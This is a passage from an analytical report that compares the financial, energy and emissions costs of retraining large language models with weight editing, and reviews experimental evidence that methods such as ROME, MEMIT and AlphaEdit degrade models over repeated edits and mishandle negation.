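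For a large laboratory, the biggest extra cost may be losing the use of its chips for other work. A run of 80 million chip-hours would occupy 100,000 chips for 33 days, during which the laboratory could not use them to answer customers' questions or train its next model. Computing capacity is also scarce. Axios reported in *AI's compute wars* (April 2026) that even record investment was not buying enough of it to meet demand.

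Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate of the sales lost by using chips for a retrain. In the second quarter of 2026, the company took in $11.6 billion in revenue and spent $5.6 billion on computing, a little over two dollars of revenue for each dollar of computing. If $160 million worth of chip time would otherwise have served customers at that rate, using it for a retrain would mean about $330 million in lost sales. The loss could be higher, since some of the $5.6 billion presumably paid for research that had not yet earned anything. It could be lower if the company could delay research instead of turning customers away.

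### Two trends in opposite directions

Cottier and colleagues studied 45 models that were among the ten largest of their time by training computation. They found that the cost of a final training run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.1). If that continued, the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. Much of the talk of unaffordable retraining probably comes from growth like this.

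The cost of training a model to a fixed level of ability falls over time, which matters more to someone repairing an existing model than the rising cost of each year's most expensive one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many tests of AI models on a single scale to compare models from different years that had never taken the same tests. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given score drops about sixfold a year. At that rate, matching a model that cost $160 million to train would cost about $27 million a year later and $4.4 million the year after that, even if chips got no cheaper. Over the first of those years, the cost of a frontier training run would rise from $160 million to $384 million at the historical rate.

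More recent evidence suggests that efficiency is improving at least as fast as before. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in ability to better methods and, according to 机器之心, thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in one run. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Larger runs could explain this as well as better methods, so the faster fall alone is weak evidence about cost.

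The sixfold fall helps somebody who wants an equally capable model more than somebody who wants the same model with one fault removed. Two models with equal test scores can make different mistakes, so a hospital that had checked the old model on its own cases would have to check the new one from the beginning. Even so, the fall means a developer would seldom choose to repeat a year-old run exactly, because the same money would buy a better model and a much smaller sum would buy an equivalent one.

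### Who can afford it

A leading laboratory can afford a full retrain of most models. On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the American securities regulator for a planned share sale. Computing is the company's largest operating expense, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, and the $5.6 billion for the second quarter works out at about $62 million a day. A $160 million retrain would have taken less than three days of that spending. By the third quarter the company was spending nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At that rate, the same retrain would have taken a day and a half of spending, and the $562 million version about five days. In 2023, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in the whole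 year, so a $160 million retrain would have taken more than a third of it.

The company's future commitments are far larger, at $542 billion to $567 billion according to Forlini and roughly $800 billion according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The gap nearly disappears when two items that Forlini lists separately are added, up to $120.5 billion for capacity from SpaceX and $125.2 billion in rent for new data centres. Mowshowitz also counts $131 billion in money on hand.

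OpenAI could spare the chips for a full retrain as well as the money. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data centres hold the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s. Running together at 35% utilisation, they would complete the 80 million chip-hours in two days. No company would stop all its other work for that, but a tenth of the chips could finish the run in less than three weeks.

A full retrain is still not a sensible way to fix one answer. Even if a $160 million retrain made ten thousand corrections, each would cost $16,000, and fine-tuning can make each one for almost nothing. But a laboratory can afford a retrain, and could do one if an error were serious enough and nothing cheaper worked.

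A large firm outside the AI industry could afford the chip time for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. That chip time cost $5.6 million, about a seventh of the $40 million that Thomson Reuters invested in its legal model. But a firm that has never pretrained a model would have to spend more, because it would first need to collect trillions of tokens and learn by experiment how to train on them. If the final run again made up between a tenth and a quarter of research computing, the whole project would need about $25 million to $58 million in chip time, before salaries. The firm would probably do better to adapt somebody else's model, as Thomson Reuters did.

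Whether a university group can afford a full retrain depends on the size of the model. Retraining a model with 10 billion weights on 600 billion tokens costs about $58,000 at the favourable rates, which a research grant might cover. Retraining a model like Llama 3.1 8B costs $1.2 million or more, and would take over a year on a cluster of 64 chips, assuming nothing broke. A frontier model is out of reach, since it needs 80 million chip-hours, or nine years on 1,000 chips. Most people who edit open models work in university groups or have even smaller budgets. When their papers call retraining prohibitive, that is true for them but not for the companies that trained the models.

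### The missing figures

Much of this uncertainty would disappear if developers published a few numbers they must already have. Some proposals call for this, though to help outsiders judge how fast AI is advancing, not what it costs to repair. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they allocate their computing. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want each company to log every job's chip-hours, chip type, model and kind of work, then publish totals. In their illustration, a company that is not holding back uses 66% of its computing for research on new capabilities.

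A total that combines the final run with all the experiments before it would not reveal the price of a retrain. Outsiders would need the developer's logged chip-hours and chip type for the final run of each released model, with pretraining, reinforcement learning and testing counted separately. The developer would also have to disclose whether the run began from random weights or from an older model, since a run that started from existing weights understates the cost of training from scratch. DeepSeek published most of this for V3 in a short table. If it had added the hours used for experiments and abandoned runs, outsiders could have compared the cost of repeating the model with the cost of developing it, without having to estimate either from a share prospectus.

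## What a full retrain costs in energy and emissions

Some papers on editing, including *Moir*, also give an environmental reason for it. The energy used by a full retrain, like its price, can be estimated from the chip-hours it takes. Retraining a large model uses as much electricity as a small town does in a year, but this is a tiny fraction of what the world's data centres use.

### From chip-hours to tonnes

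Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, set out the usual calculation:

energy in kWh = hours × number of chips × average watts per chip × overhead ÷ 1,000

emissions in tonnes = energy in kWh × kg of CO₂ equivalent per kWh ÷ 1,000

The overhead is the data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity that reaches its computers, and cooling accounts for most of the difference between the two. CO₂ equivalent expresses other greenhouse gases, such as methane, as the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming.

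The run of 10^26 operations priced earlier takes about 80 million chip-hours. If each chip draws one kilowatt, including its share of the server, network and cooling, the run uses 80 gigawatt-hours (GWh). That would supply about 7,600 American households for a year, based on the 10,500 kWh per household in Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use*. It is also about 0.016% of the 485 terawatt-hours that data centres used in 2025, a figure from Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (April 2026).

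The assumed one kilowatt is close to what others have found. Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré (2026), in *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model*, report monitored electricity use for the French supercomputer Jean Zay that works out to 0.90 kWh per H100 chip-hour. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured the electricity use of the chips that trained Olmo 3 and added estimates for the servers and cooling, which gives 1.31 kWh per chip-hour. At these rates, the 80 million chip-hours use 72 to 105 GWh.

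Utilisation matters more. At 15% instead of 35%, the run needs 187 million chip-hours and up to 187 GWh. Actual energy use would be somewhat lower, because a waiting chip draws less power. In Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, the chips that updated the model spent about three-quarters of their time waiting and drew 130 to 220 watts, while those generating text drew about 600.

Emissions depend most on where the run takes place. *Green Code or Costly Code?* (2026) cites a range of 24 to 626 grams of CO₂ equivalent per kWh across 365 regional grids. The same 80 GWh would emit about 1,900 tonnes on the cleanest grid and 50,000 on the dirtiest, where coal supplies much of the power. On the Texas grid that powered Olmo 3, at 332 grams, it would emit about 27,000 tonnes. For comparison, Patterson and colleagues put a passenger jet's round trip between San Francisco and New York at 180 tonnes.

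Even for a single data centre, estimated emissions per kWh depend on whether the company's clean power purchases are counted. Google's data centre in Iowa drew on a grid that emitted 478 grams per kWh in December 2020. Patterson and colleagues, most of whom worked for Google, reduced that figure to 80 grams by deducting the clean power the company had bought on that grid for the same hours.

Making the chips, servers and cooling equipment also causes emissions. Léobet and colleagues spread these over the equipment's working life and estimate about 17 grams per chip-hour, including leaked refrigerant and emergency diesel. Morrison and colleagues use 13 grams, which they call a rough approximation because chip manufacturers don't disclose the data. At those rates, equipment adds 1,000 to 1,400 tonnes of emissions for the 80 million chip-hours, less than 3% of the total on the dirtiest grid.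 In France, where electricity emitted only 21.7 grams per kWh in 2024, equipment accounted for 46% of the total for Jean Zay's H100 chips.

Water estimates differ mainly in whether they include power stations. Olmo 3's data centre cools its chips in a closed loop and consumes no water on site, but generating its electricity took 1.29 litres per kWh. At that rate, 80 GWh would take about 103 million litres, none of it at the data centre. Léobet and colleagues count only on-site water, and put Lucie's share at 76,000 litres. Their own figure of 0.86 litres per kWh for French electricity would add roughly 450,000. (Even the 76,000 looks too high, since it assigns Lucie 5% of the whole supercomputer's water when the training run used 5% of one part of it.)

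### The five-car figure

Much of the concern about training emissions goes back to Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*. They ran several language models for up to a day each, recorded the power draw, and multiplied it by the developers' published training times. Their best-known figure was 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of CO₂ equivalent, about as much as five cars emit over their lifetimes, fuel included.

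That figure was for a neural architecture search, in which a program tries out many network designs. Training one ordinary model, the larger version of the original transformer, emitted 192 pounds, less than a three-thousandth as much. Strubell and colleagues' summary table listed both numbers under the heading "Training one model", which made them easy to confuse. According to Patterson and colleagues, the popular press then reported the search's emissions as those from training a single model.

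The 284 tonnes was also far too high for the search itself. The engineers had tested the candidate designs on a small stand-in task, but Strubell and colleagues had assumed full-size training. Patterson and colleagues found that this made the energy estimate 18.7 times too high for an average organisation. Because Google also used more efficient chips and a more efficient data centre, the emissions estimate was 88 times too high, and their corrected figure was 3.2 tonnes. For one ordinary training run on the same type of chip in an average American data centre, they raised the earlier estimate from 87 kilograms to 136.

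*BSTabDiff* (2026), a paper on generating synthetic tables of data, still repeats the misreading that training a single AI model can emit as much as five cars. Training many large models now does emit that much, and training the biggest emits far more, but the search is not evidence for this.

Researchers on editing also cite this literature. *Stable Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2024), for example, cites the 2021 paper. Yet that paper mainly found that the choice of model, chip and data centre can change the footprint of training by a factor of 100 to 1,000. A developer worried about emissions could therefore cut most of them by moving the retrain to a cleaner grid.

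### Measured and disclosed runs

BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights that a large research collaboration trained in France in 2022, has one of the fullest accounts of training emissions. Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023), in *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*, calculated that its chips used 433 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity, which produced emissions equivalent to 24.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide. They then measured the power that the computers, network and cooling drew when no program was running. This idle power added 14.6 tonnes, and manufacturing the equipment added another 11.2, for a total of 50.5. A developer could therefore have reported about 25 or 50 tonnes for the same run, depending on whether the figure included idle power and manufacturing.

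Meta's disclosures are less comprehensive. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) lists them as 74 MWh for Llama 2 7B and 1,022 MWh for Llama 3.1 8B. The later model is hardly bigger, but Meta trained it on far more text. According to Morrison and colleagues, Meta assumed that the chips ran at full power throughout. The conversion used above gives 580 to 1,350 MWh for Llama 3.1 8B, depending on utilisation, so Meta's figure is plausible.

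The largest estimate for a single training run is for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours, used 310 GWh of energy and produced 150,000 tonnes of emissions.

| Model | Energy of the final run | Emissions | What the figures include |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1,287 MWh | 552 t | Computers and cooling |
| BLOOM, narrow count | 433 MWh | 25 t | Chips only |
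| BLOOM, wide count | 690 MWh | 50 t | Also idle power, cooling and manufacture |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,022 MWh | 420 t | Chips at full power, with cooling in the emissions |
| Lucie 7B | About 520 MWh | 21 t | Computers and cooling, with manufacture in the emissions |
| Olmo 3 32B Instruct | 1,520 MWh | 505 t | Chips measured, the rest estimated |
| Grok 4 | 310,000 MWh | 150,000 t | An outside estimate |

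Training GPT-3 used three times as much energy as BLOOM's chips did but emitted 22 times as much carbon dioxide, mainly because BLOOM was trained on lower-carbon French electricity. Old energy figures are also a poor guide to new models. GPT-3's training took 3.14 × 10^23 operations, and at the same energy per operation, a run of 10^26 operations would need 410 GWh instead of 80 GWh.

Estimates for closed models are much less certain because the energy used to train many of the most influential ones is undisclosed (*Hugging Carbon*, 2026). For Grok 4, AlgeriaTech's *The Stanford Number That Reframes the AI Debate* reports a Stanford estimate of 72,816 tonnes, about half of Epoch AI's. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) estimates 15,000 tonnes for GPT-4, close to an earlier estimate of 12,000 to 15,000. The same method gives 220 tonnes for BLOOM, four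 times the most complete direct count, because it used the wrong location and electricity mix.

As with money, the final run accounts for only part of the total. Developing the Olmo 3 family took about 12.3 GWh and emitted 4,251 tonnes. The final runs used 18% of the chip-hours, not counting those spent generating training data. For BLOOM, the final run caused 37% of the project's computing emissions, according to *BLOOM* (2022). Retraining Olmo 3 32B Instruct would use 1.52 GWh, about an eighth of the energy used to develop the family.

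If the fault came from the last stages of post-training, the developer could repeat only those stages. They used 5.7 MWh for the Instruct model, less than 0.4% of what the earlier stages used. They used 98 MWh for the version that reasons at length before answering, because reinforcement learning required it to generate so much text.

### Training against use

A retrain adds to the energy of training, while some other corrections add to the energy of every answer. Patterson and colleagues put both into one formula:

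footprint = (training energy + queries × energy per query) × emissions per kWh

*How much energy does ChatGPT use* estimates about 0.3 watt-hours for a typical query, and substantially more for long inputs or for models that reason at length. Suppose a model took 80 GWh to train and stays in service for a year. Training's share of its energy then depends on the traffic and on the kind of query:

| Queries a day | Energy per query | Energy for a year of queries | Training's share |
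|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.3 Wh | 1.1 GWh | 99% |
| 1 billion | 0.3 Wh | 110 GWh | 42% |
| 1 billion | 3 Wh | 1,095 GWh | 7% |

BLOOM is an extreme example of a model with little traffic. Luccioni and colleagues ran it on a cloud server for about 18 days. It answered 230,768 requests and used 914 kWh, or 4 watt-hours per request. About three-quarters of that energy went only to keeping the model in memory. At that rate, the deployment would have taken 23 years to use as much energy as the chips used in training.

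Most recent work holds that, across the industry, running AI models has a larger footprint than training them. *Expert Assessment* (2025) describes inference as the dominant source of operational emissions, and *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) puts it at 80 to 90% of all AI computing power. In *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI*, Bahi, Ourici and Gasmi (2026) conclude more cautiously that inference can rival or exceed training over a model's lifetime.

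The 80 to 90% figure for inference is weaker evidence than it looks. Patterson and colleagues quoted the same range in 2021 from a 2019 estimate by the chip maker Nvidia. Amazon's cloud business also claimed 90% in 2019. Both companies sold hardware or services for inference. Inference's share of all computing is also a poor guide to its share for any one model, and dividing energy between training and inference leaves out the experiments that precede a final run.

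Developers could publish the footprint of training their own models. Mistral, a French company, came close in July 2025 with a life-cycle analysis of its model Mistral Large 2, which two outside consultancies reviewed. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) gives a total of 20,400 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent and 281 million litres of water. It describes this total as the footprint of training but also as the impact "after 18 months of usage", so the figures cover both training and use. TechSpot's *How much pollution does AI create?* reports that training and inference together caused 85.5% of the emissions. Mistral did not publish the split between the two, and proposes that companies should be free to keep it private.

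A 400-token reply from Mistral's assistant causes 1.14 grams of emissions. Even if training had caused the whole 85.5%, about 15 billion such replies would emit as much.

### The energy of a correction

By Patterson's formula, a correction that lengthens every query can use more energy than a one-off repair. In an example from Patterson and colleagues, inference takes 90% of a model's energy and training takes 10%. At that split, raising the energy of every query by 11% over the model's lifetime would add as much energy use as the whole training run.

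For the 80 GWh model, with a billion queries a day at 0.3 watt-hours each, a standing note would take longer to use as much energy as a full retrain. Suppose the operator adds a 200-token note to every query, and that this raises the energy per query by 40%, the share of extra computation worked out earlier for a 500-token exchange. The note would use 44 GWh a year, so it would take nearly two years to match the retrain. Caching would lengthen that time considerably, and retrieval that adds text only to relevant questions would use far less energy. Agents that call the model many times per task would shorten the time, because the model processes the note on each call.

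Editing can save far less energy when it replaces fine-tuning instead of a full retrain. *Tug of Watts* (2026), a study of models that answer medical questions, reports 1.07 kWh for fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B and 2.75 kWh for Qwen3 14B. Meta's 1,022 MWh would cover about 950,000 of the Llama runs. Wang and colleagues found that the energy used in fine-tuning rises linearly with the number of tokens processed.

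Nobody appears to have published a measured comparison of the energy used by weight edits with that used by fine-tuning or retraining. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* discusses energy consumption among the broader effects of editing, and Bahi and colleagues say that few energy figures for fine-tuning have been reported. The nearest measurement is in *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (2024), which tests ways to stop a model from repeating text it has memorised. Its 1,216 experiments on full-size models averaged 1.35 kWh each, but that average combines all the methods.

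The fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B took three hours, which implies a draw of about 356 watts. If editing draws the same power, the 14 seconds that Ren and colleagues reported for one AlphaEdit edit would use roughly 1.4 watt-hours. The original MEMIT preparation takes much longer, at 40 hours for Llama 2 7B.

| Remedy | Energy | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Full retrain, 10^26 operations | 80 GWh | Chip-hours at 1 kW |
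| Full retrain, Llama 3.1 8B | 1,022 MWh | Meta's disclosure |
| Continued pretraining and post-training, Thomson | About 88 MWh | Chip-hours at 1 kW |
| MEMIT's original preparation, Llama 2 7B | About 14 kWh | 40 hours at 356 W |
| Fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B | 1.07 kWh | *Tug of Watts* |
| One AlphaEdit edit, without preparation | About 1.4 Wh | 14 seconds at 356 W |

It isn't safe to assume that an edit uses less energy than fine-tuning. On these figures, preparing a model for its first edit could take 13 times as much energy as fine-tuning a similar model. The shortcut that Gupta and colleagues found would reduce the 14 kWh to about 36 watt-hours if the energy falls in proportion to the text processed, and editing would then use much less energy than fine-tuning.

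A correction can also be supplied as text added to each query. Reading 200 retrieved tokens takes an 8-billion-weight model 3.2 × 10^12 operations, or about 0.0026 watt-hours if the chips work as efficiently as in training. At that rate, the added text would use as much energy as the edit after about 540 queries, as much as the fine-tuning run after 420,000, and as much as Meta's training run after 400 billion. An operator with a popular small model might therefore save energy by putting a correction into the weights, through either editing or fine-tuning.

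The environmental benefit of editing has so far been asserted but not measured. It is also unclear whether any firm has chosen to edit weights for environmental reasons. Mistral AI, which has studied its own environmental footprint more closely than most, advises users to choose a model of the right size, group their queries and learn to use AI well, but does not mention editing.

### Many models and single sites

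One retrain uses little energy compared with a whole industry, but the savings from avoiding retrains could add up if many operators had to keep their models current. If 1,000 operators each fully retrained a model like Llama 3.1 8B every month, they would use 12.3 terawatt-hours a year, or about 2.5% of what data centres used in 2025. On a coal-heavy grid, avoiding this energy use would prevent millions of tonnes of emissions.

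But editing saves that energy only if the operators would otherwise have retrained, and hardly any of them would at a million dollars or more each time. If all 1,000 fine-tuned every month instead, at 1.07 kWh a run, they would use about 13 MWh a year, which is the most that editing could save.

A better case for editing is that it might keep a model in service longer, so that the energy used to train it serves more queries. Mistral makes the general point that companies should ensure training is "amortized, and not wasted". But this would save energy only if a developer postponed the next model because the old one was easy to correct. Leading developers release new models every few months to offer greater ability, which editing a few facts does not provide.

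A training run can affect one place much more than its share of world consumption suggests. If 100,000 chips did the 80 million chip-hours in 33 days, the local grid would have to supply about 100 megawatts throughout. The largest runs need more, and *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a paper from the electricity research institute EPRI, identifies frontier model training as a particular driver of renewed growth in electricity demand. Water use could also matter in a dry region. Léobet and colleagues cite a survey in which French data centres used 0.25 to 0.30 litres per kWh on site. At that rate the run would use 20 to 24 million litres over the 33 days, though it would use none with closed-loop cooling like Olmo 3's.

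Cancelling the retrain would help people living near the data centre only if the chips then stood idle. Patterson and colleagues could argue in 2021 that data centres had spare capacity much of the time, but leading laboratories are now short of chips. A laboratory that avoided a retrain would most likely use the chips to answer customers' questions or train something else, so the site would draw about as much power and water as before.

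## What weight edits do to the rest of the model

The case for editing depends on each edit changing one answer and leaving the others alone. The formulas behind ROME and MEMIT keep the average disturbance small but don't eliminate it, so only experiments can show whether it matters and whether it builds up with repeated edits. With most methods it builds up quickly, and even successful edits often change less of the model's knowledge than their scores suggest.

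### Editing one fact after another

Ren and colleagues tested nine methods that change or add weights and two that store corrections outside the weights. They edited three general-purpose models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) and a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and checked some results on two larger models, with 13 and 14 billion weights. The facts came from three datasets. ZsRE is a standard question-answering set, the second contains false statements about well-known people and things, and ELKEN describes whole events, such as a founder starting a company in a certain city and appointing its chief executive.

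The researchers made 1, 10 or 100 edits, then worked through each full data set one edit at a time. Each model wrote its answers unaided, and a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, judged whether they meant the same as the reference answers. People agreed with 96% of its judgments in a sample of 250.

Most of the methods failed well before the end of the full ZsRE set, which has more than 1,000 edits. The table shows reliability for Llama 3.1 8B, measured over all the edits made so far.

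| Method | 1 edit | 10 | 20 | 50 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 83% | 83% | 83% | 83% | 84% | 80% | 74% | 69% |
| MEMIT | 79% | 74% | 73% | 75% | 73% | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| ROME | 80% | 73% | 43% | 2% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| MEND | 18% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

By the end, the models edited with ROME, MEMIT and MEND also got every unrelated question wrong. The zeros therefore mean that these models had stopped giving usable answers at all, not that they had gone back to their old ones. MEMIT's failure is the most worrying for an operator, who could not have predicted it from the reliability score at 500 edits.

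### How AlphaEdit limits the damage

AlphaEdit did best among the methods that change weights. It solves much the same problem as MEMIT but removes every part of the change that would affect inputs common in ordinary text. In the two-input layer from the earlier worked example, if ordinary text never activated the second input, AlphaEdit would change only how the layer responds to that input. For the subject's key, (1, 0.5), adding 2 to the weight from the second input to the second output raises that output by the required 1. The output for the common input (1, 0) stays the same. The output for (0, 1) shifts by 2, but ordinary text would not produce that input.

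No direction in a real layer is completely unused, so the user sets a threshold below which a direction counts as free. AlphaEdit also has a setting that limits the size of each change, and the results depend heavily on it. When Ren and colleagues lowered this setting from 10 to 1 for Llama 3.1 8B, reliability rose from 65% to 87% after a single edit but fell from 67% to 37% after the full sequence. On Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, AlphaEdit scored almost nothing after the full sequence with either value. The user therefore has to tune the method for each model and may find no setting that works for some of them.

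After the full ZsRE sequence, Llama 3.1 8B scored as follows on the four standard tests. GRACE stores altered internal values outside the weights and uses them when a query closely matches a stored edit. SCR is the retrieval system described earlier.

| Method | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 2.7% | 2.4% | 14.3% | 3.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 69.5% | 55.5% | 8.4% | 8.6% |
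| GRACE | 60.3% | 2.7% | 10.9% | 3.3% |
| SCR | 84.4% | 75.6% | 16.0% | 46.4% |

AlphaEdit's reliability is close to the 64.5% that Yang and colleagues measured after 3,000 edits to a similar model, so the reliability figure looks sound. Its weakness is portability. The edited model could usually repeat a new fact but could seldom use it, for example to work out who is married to the new Prime Minister. With SCR, the model did this more than five times as often, because it was given the new fact as text.

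AlphaEdit did worse with the other data. On the false statements about well-known subjects, its reliability was 31%, and accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 30% to 1%. With SCR, reliability was 88% and accuracy on unrelated questions was 28%. On the event data, accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 57% to 20% with AlphaEdit and to 51% with SCR.

### What the locality scores measure

Ren and colleagues' locality score measures accuracy on questions unrelated to the edit. They define locality as a comparison with the unedited model, which should give that model a near-perfect score. According to their appendix, however, the judge compared answers on all four tests with reference answers. The unedited model scored only 14.3% because it got most of the unrelated questions wrong. On this reading, AlphaEdit's fall from 14.3% to 8.4% means the model lost about four in ten of its correct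 answers.

The appendix also reports a check that does follow the definition, by comparing answers word for word with the unedited model's. With AlphaEdit, 21% of the answers to unrelated questions were identical to the originals after one edit, and only 1.3% were after the full sequence. The check is strict, since a harmless change of wording counts as a failure. With SCR, 65% were identical after one edit and 46% after the full sequence, so retrieved text also changes how a model answers unrelated questions, though it does not seem to make the answers less accurate. With GRACE, 100% were identical, mainly because it hardly reacts to anything except the original wording of an edit.

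A further experiment distinguishes damage to the model from failure to learn the new fact. Ren and colleagues gave the edited models the same retrieved text that SCR uses, so the correct fact was usually in the prompt. After the full sequence of edits, the model edited with AlphaEdit scored 82% on reliability, nearly as good as the unedited model with retrieval. But it scored 27% on portability, compared with 46% for the unedited model. Editing had made the model worse at reasoning from facts in its prompt. Models edited with ROME still scored zero after 100 edits, even with the retrieved text.

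### Reasoning models argue with the edit

Editing was less successful in the reasoning model. In a sequence of what appears to be 100 edits, its average over the four tests was 60.19 with SCR, 24.16 with AlphaEdit and 0.25 with ROME. (Because of the way Ren and colleagues scored locality, a method that made every edit perfectly and changed nothing else would average about 79, not 100.)

The model's written reasoning shows one way that edits fail. An edit was meant to make the model name Dagobert as the father of Eteocles, a figure from Greek myth. The model began with "Dagobert?", but within a few sentences it wrote that Eteocles was a king of the Franks and changed its answer to Clovis I. Dagobert was a Frankish king, so the edit seems to have changed how the model identified Eteocles without making it keep the intended answer.

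It may be unfair to count every such case against editing. The new "fact" was false, and a model should have less confidence in a claim that conflicts with the rest of its knowledge. A true correction might hold up better because the rest of that knowledge would support it. However, *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* cites earlier work that found it easier to insert a falsehood into a model than to correct a mistake. Nearly all editing tests turn true answers into false ones, so they are a poor guide to whether true corrections would work better or worse.

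### Why small changes might do so much damage

Ren and colleagues offer a theory of the damage, based on how unevenly a model uses the space available to it. A layer in Llama 3.1 8B puts out 4,096 numbers for each token. Mathematically, one can replace these with 4,096 new directions, ordered by how much the output varies along each of them in ordinary text. The output varies a lot along a few directions and hardly at all along many others. The theory compares the push that an edit gives along a direction with the normal variation there:

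R_k = √n × |c_k| / σ_k

Here c_k is how far the edit pushes the output along direction k, n is the number of text samples, and σ_k measures the total variation along that direction, so σ_k / √n is the typical size of that variation. If R_k is above 1, the edit has moved the output further along that direction than ordinary text usually does.

In layer 30, the strongest direction has a measured σ of 4,922 and the weakest has 0.0000385. Dividing these by √n, which is about 316 for 100,000 samples, gives typical sizes of about 15.6 and 0.00000012. A push of 0.01 is less than a tenth of a percent of the strongest direction's typical size, but about 82,000 times the weakest's.

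In the worst case, repeated edits all push the same way along a weak direction, and the distortion after T edits is T times the distortion after one. If the pushes varied randomly in sign, they would partly cancel, and the distortion would grow only with the square root of T.

The theory depends on three assumptions:

- The layer's output varies very little along some directions.
- Each edit is small enough for a straight-line approximation to describe its effect.
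- The directions themselves stay roughly the same from one edit to the next.

The measurements support the first assumption well. The third holds for the strongest directions during early edits but fails quickly for the weak directions, which the theory is about. Ren and colleagues treat this assumption as an idealisation and argue that the real damage may be worse than the formula predicts.

A more serious gap is that a large R_k may do no harm. Weak directions may carry nothing that later layers use, and nothing in the theory implies that they do. The measurements suggest that R_k is a poor predictor of damage. After a single edit with AlphaEdit, MEMIT or ROME, R_k was above 1 in over 99.9% of the directions in most of the layers measured, yet models with one edit mostly work. With MEND, it was above 1 in at most 14 of the 4,096 directions, yet MEND ruined the model within ten edits. In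 layers 10 to 30, the average shift after one edit was identical to two decimal places for AlphaEdit, MEMIT and ROME. Three different methods are unlikely to match this closely, so the measurement may have picked up something other than the edits.

Other measurements link the collapse to changes in the strong directions. Ren and colleagues compared the ten strongest directions before and after editing, on a scale where 1 means no change. With ROME, the score was 0.97 after ten edits, 0.27 after 20 and 0.03 after 50, while reliability fell from 73% to 43% to 2%. With AlphaEdit, the score was still 0.96 after the full set of edits. The model therefore seems to fail when edits disturb the main structure of its internal representations, whether or not the damage starts in the weak directions.

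Ren and colleagues call their account "a falsifiable hypothesis rather than a conclusive theory". They also say their results don't justify rejecting weight editing altogether, since it may still work under careful constraints or with better ways of limiting each change.

### Edits that ignore the word "not"

An edit may also score high on reliability while teaching the model little. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares editing with adversarial attacks, in which a tiny, meaningless change to an input makes a network give an answer the attacker has chosen. Editing also looks for the smallest change to the weights that produces a chosen output, and the procedure doesn't require that change to depend on the meaning of the sentence.

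The researchers tested nine methods descended from ROME on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, making 2,000 edits in batches of 100. One edit changed the French actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English. They then asked the model to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". A model that had learned the new fact should name any language except English. They also tried the reverse, editing in the statement that Darrieux's mother tongue is not English and then asking what it is.

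These results for AlphaEdit on Llama 3 8B show the share of cases in which the model gave the edited word. A model that applied the edits correctly would score high in the second column and low in the last two.

| Data set | Edited with "is", asked "is" | Edited with "is", asked "is not" | Edited with "is not", asked "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 96% | 73% | 83% |
| ZsRE | 94% | 88% | 87% |
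| MQuAKE | 91% | 53% | 73% |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 65% | 4% | 36% |

The result is less surprising given that these methods write the new value at the last token of the subject's name. The model processes text from left to right, so its computation at "Darrieux" cannot depend on whether "is" or "is not" follows, and the edited layer returns the same value in both cases. Only the processing of later tokens can take the "not" into account, and the edit does nothing to help with that.

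Liu and colleagues say that every method collapses on every data set, which overstates their own results. On Wiki-CounterFact, Llama answered the negated question with the edited word only 4 to 8% of the time. It is also unclear how much of the failure is due to editing. An unedited model might complete "is not" with "French" quite often, and the main results don't include that rate.

In their other test, which avoids that difficulty, they asked the edited model to judge whether statements such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" were true or false. After MEMIT edits on CounterFact, Qwen2.5-7B completed the sentence with the new answer 93% of the time but judged the statement true only 37% of the time. Across the nine methods, the share judged true ranged from 27% to 37%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the edited models mostly rejected statements that they would produce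 when asked to finish the sentence.

An edit may be enough for a product that answers direct questions in predictable wording, but it is much less safe in one that checks documents for errors, because the model may mark the corrected fact as false.

### Which other answers should change

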